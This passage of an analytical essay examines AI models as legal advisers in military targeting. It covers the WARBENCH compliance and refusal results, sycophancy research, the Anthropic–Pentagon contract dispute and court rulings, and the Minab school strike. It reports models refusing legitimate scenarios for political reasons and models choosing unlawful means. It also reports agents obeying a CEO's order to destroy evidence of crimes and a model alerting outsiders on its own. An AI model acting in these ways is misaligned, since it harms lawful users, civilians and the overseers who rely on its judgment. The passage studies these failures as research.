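The difference between the tests still matters, because a law-following AI has to avoid unlawful means as well as refuse unlawful orders. GPT-4o nearly always refused when the request was plainly illegal. But it chose unlawful means in a third of the simulations, although nobody had told it to attack civilians. A military command that tested only for refusals would have missed these choices.

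### Newer models and real battles

The best available test of more recent models is *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which took 136 situations from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names and asked nine models for a plan. Military law experts turned the legal rules into checklists, which three AI models used to grade the plans. The tests took place in January and February 2026, so these models, too, now have successors.

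| Model | Legally compliant decisions | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Three small models that run on a laptop | 31.0% to 38.5% | 0.7% to 1.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 also did the grading, so each helped mark its own work. The checklists limit this problem but may not remove it. The scores also compare models with one another, not with human staff officers.

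Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, and attacks on protected sites another 27%. The stronger models mostly made subtle mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when a plan had several aims. The smaller models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals have legal protection. Models that named the relevant rule usually followed it, so most violations seem to have come from overlooking a rule. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering improved their compliance, much as explaining a conclusion aloud helped Huntley's analysts.

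The models' refusals had little to do with the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 25 of the 136 scenarios, more than twice as many as Claude Opus 4.6, but its plans were less lawful than Claude's when it did answer. The three leading commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused scenarios set in the former Soviet Union, where the violence was comparable. These refusals apparently depended on how politically sensitive the subject was. Johns and colleagues likewise found that words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" could make some older models refuse a legitimate question. An AI that refuses for such reasons would offer little protection against unlawful plans and would frustrate commanders who are acting within the law.

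The results for small models matter most near the front, where a unit that loses its data link may have to run a model on its own computer. Engineers often compress such models to save memory, and compression cut the compliance of Llama 3.2 3B from 31.0% to 7.5%. Lawyers are also scarcest near the front, so a unit with no lawyer would have the least reliable AI as well, unless small models have improved a great deal.

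### Orders from the boss and claims of authority

In *WARBENCH*, the models made their own plans, so it did not test whether a model would refuse an unlawful order from its principal. The closest test is *I must delete the evidence* (2026), in which the chief executive of a fictional company tells an AI agent to destroy evidence of fraud and violent crime. Each model faced the scenario ten times. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time, Grok-4 refused five times, and DeepSeek v3.2 refused once. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed every time, and Nova 2 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was committing a crime.

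In those runs, Nova 2 behaved like the AI henchman that O'Keefe and colleagues describe. It recognised that the conduct was illegal and went ahead anyway, so better legal training would not have helped. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes refused and also tried to warn other employees or the authorities. Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, a later model might refuse in the same way but not tell outsiders.

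Commanders giving an unlawful order more often make clear what they want, give a favourable account of the facts, or cite a higher authority's opinion than say that the order is unlawful. AI models are vulnerable to all three because of sycophancy, a tendency to abandon a correct answer to agree with the user. One cause is training on human ratings that reward agreement.

*DLawBench* (2026) compared the legal advice that models gave clients with court records. The models often accepted a client's version of events and used their legal knowledge to support it. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) cites a similar result for an AI agent that assessed sales leads. When a representative with a stake in the outcome contradicted the records, the agent nearly always believed the representative. An agent that did the same in a strike cell would believe the officer who wanted the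 strike, even when the intelligence file contradicted that officer.

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models gave way more often to a claim attributed to an expert than to the user's own opinion. They also gave way more on questions with no single right answer, and many proportionality judgments are of that kind. Reasoning step by step usually reduced the effect, but it sometimes led a model to reason its way to the wrong answer.

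*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tested how AI models respond to misleading legal authority. As the researchers added more false material, accuracy on legal questions fell from 35.7% to 14.8%, a steeper relative drop than on medical questions. Larger models were worse at resisting the false material, with GPT-OSS 120B, for example, accepting it more readily than the much smaller Qwen-3 8B. Larger models also made better use of correct authority, so their deference helped or hurt them depending on whether the source was right. Such a model would probably have benefited from a sound Office of Legal Counsel opinion but also repeated the errors in Yoo's.

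None of these experiments put a model under a military commander, and *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* reports that studies disagree about whether a challenger's authority makes a difference. The experiments still weaken the argument that an AI would advise more independently than a lawyer with a career to protect, because training can make a model tend to agree with whoever is asking.

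### Whether people follow AI advice

The danger of bad AI advice depends partly on whether people follow it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared people who received advice from an AI, people who received it from a human, and people who received none. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed what they did when their choices had real rewards. All three groups were also about equally confident in their decisions.

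This is mildly reassuring, but the participants were not making security decisions. An officer in a strike cell has a deadline and a superior waiting for an answer. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey argue that AI output encourages people to defer to it because it looks authoritative, and that developers rarely test for this kind of reliance. Shoker formerly led a geopolitics team at OpenAI, and Dorsey teaches international law.

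Workload may matter more than trust. One Israeli officer reported having 20 seconds for each name on an AI-generated list, which leaves little time to act on doubts about the software. A better experiment would give military staff a mix of sound and faulty AI recommendations, vary the time they had, and count how many of the faulty ones they accepted. Repeating the experiment with a human lawyer's recommendations would show whether people defer more to AI than to a lawyer.

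### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The largest public dispute over limits on military AI began as a contract negotiation. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The department's terms of use allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

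The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, based largely on undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

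Anthropic gave reasons other than illegality for refusing the two uses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI can do things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

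Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's contractors. The label is for suppliers that might expose the government to risks such as spying or sabotage. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which he said could force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

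Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The next day President Trump accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution, and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

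### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the federal court in California ruled largely for the company. It held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond beforehand and misapplied the first law. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect. The court also noted that officials had continued negotiating with Anthropic right after the announcement and were still discussing work with its newer model, Mythos. But it said the department could choose another supplier.

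The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law, a 2018 statute on supply chain security. In April it had declined to suspend the label while the case continued, citing the ongoing war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the label two to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority held that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also mentioned a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which is in tension with Amodei's statement.

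The two courts treated refusals by Claude differently. The California order describes an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial model refused some of the agency's prompts and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The appeals court counted refusals as support for calling Claude a security risk. At a hearing in May, one of the judges in the majority had worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. An AI with a legal side-constraint is supposed to refuse when the government wants something unlawful. A developer would have to show that its model refuses only in such cases, and the *WARBENCH* refusals suggest this would have been hard in early 2026.

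On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November 2026, so the September ruling remained in force.

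### Who decides what is lawful

A clause allowing "all lawful uses" excludes unlawful ones, but in practice the department and the government's lawyers would decide which uses are unlawful. The department could, for example, use an AI to plan its strikes on suspected drug boats, and a supplier who objected would be disputing an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel.

The department has a good argument against letting suppliers decide. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces depend on. This objection is stronger than Sulmasy and Yoo's complaint about judge advocates, who are at least public officials.

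Anthropic's best reply is that its AI is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The armed forces need that information, just as they would need to hear from a manufacturer that its missile cannot tell a bus from a tank. Anthropic's position on surveillance is harder to defend on grounds of reliability, because it rests partly on a view of what the law should forbid. That view may be sound, but it is up to Congress to make it law.

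Anthropic also had less control than the word "veto" suggests. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used Claude. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a tool that scores prompts for risk, but the tool cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The company would have learned of a violation only from someone in the government or from a leak. Military lawyers who are excluded from discussions have the same difficulty.

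An AI's refusal achieves least in the situation Hegseth described in his remark about other suppliers. In the longer term, if suppliers who insist on limits lose their contracts and more compliant ones keep theirs, suppliers will have a commercial incentive to build models that refuse less, unless legislation imposes the same limits on all of them.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sensors and helps staff find and rank targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Shoker and Dorsey, US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, and language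 models helped identify and prioritise them. Fox News reported that the US military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" but said that humans made the final decisions.

A human decision can mean anything from a long discussion to a click. Strikes hit an average of about 340 targets a day over those 38 days. If legal advisers had spent half an hour reviewing each one, they would have needed about 170 hours a day, or the full shifts of about 21 lawyers. The United States has roughly 5,000 judge advocates on active duty, so it could have managed this. No official account shows whether it did, or how long anyone spent on a typical target.

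Early in the war, a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began.

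Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He also said that a human makes the final decision. His uncertainty is consistent with the California court's finding that Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its model. As a result, the company most able to correct a fault in Claude may not learn of it.

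The three explanations in the press would point to different failures. If the intelligence was out of date, the process failed at the second of the five steps, and a lawyer who saw only a file describing a military site would probably have approved the strike. Software could help by flagging old pictures. If somebody ignored a warning, the failure came later and better data would not have prevented it. Too much reliance on AI could cause either failure, because staff who trust a ranked list may not check its sources or listen to a colleague who doubts it.

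No findings have been published, so there is also no official account of the legal review. It is unclear whether a legal adviser saw the target, what the file contained, or whether the adviser asked how old the information was, which was the lawyer's first question in the invented warehouse case.

AI could also help staff to protect civilians. Shoker and Dorsey describe a Pentagon report on new tools, including a "civilian environment layer" for Maven. During an army exercise, the tools reportedly cut the time needed to check information about civilians by 97%. Speed is useful in dynamic targeting, but the figure does not show whether the checks became more accurate. The centre that developed the tools shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

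Better tools can also make the law more demanding, because a precaution that takes two minutes is feasible in many more strikes than one that takes an hour. A commander who had such a tool and did not use it would find it harder to justify a mistake.

### What simulations miss and secrecy hides

Tests give the model a written description of the situation, and someone has already decided what to include. In the strikes near Kunduz in 2009 and on Gaza City in 2002, the problem lay in how the situation was described. *WARBENCH* tries to simulate flawed descriptions by deleting up to 80% of the sentences in a scenario or adding contradictory reports, and the models did much worse under these conditions. But random deletions differ from an officer leaving out the one fact that would have stopped the strike.

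Simulations also leave out the military command that would use the model. Shoker and Dorsey argue that testers should examine the whole system: the model, its data and screens, the people using it, the chain of command and the pace of operations. A model that spots 92% of legal problems may add little if nobody has time to read its warnings. It might also be more useful than its score suggests if a warning leads a tired analyst to look again. Over several months, staff may learn which wording gets a plan approved, which a one-afternoon test cannot reveal.

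Armed forces may use different models from the ones researchers can test. Claude Gov, for example, has different safeguards and terms from the commercial version. Results from public models are therefore a rough guide to how a model would perform for a military command, and could overstate or understate its performance.

Evidence from real deployments could fill these gaps, but most of it is secret. The public seldom hears about AI in targeting, or about legal advice, unless a strike goes badly wrong or a dispute reaches a court. The Pentagon could release some of the missing information without revealing any target by publishing, for each month of a campaign, how many targets AI systems proposed, how many of these targets legal advisers reviewed, and how many strikes commanders changed or cancelled as a result.
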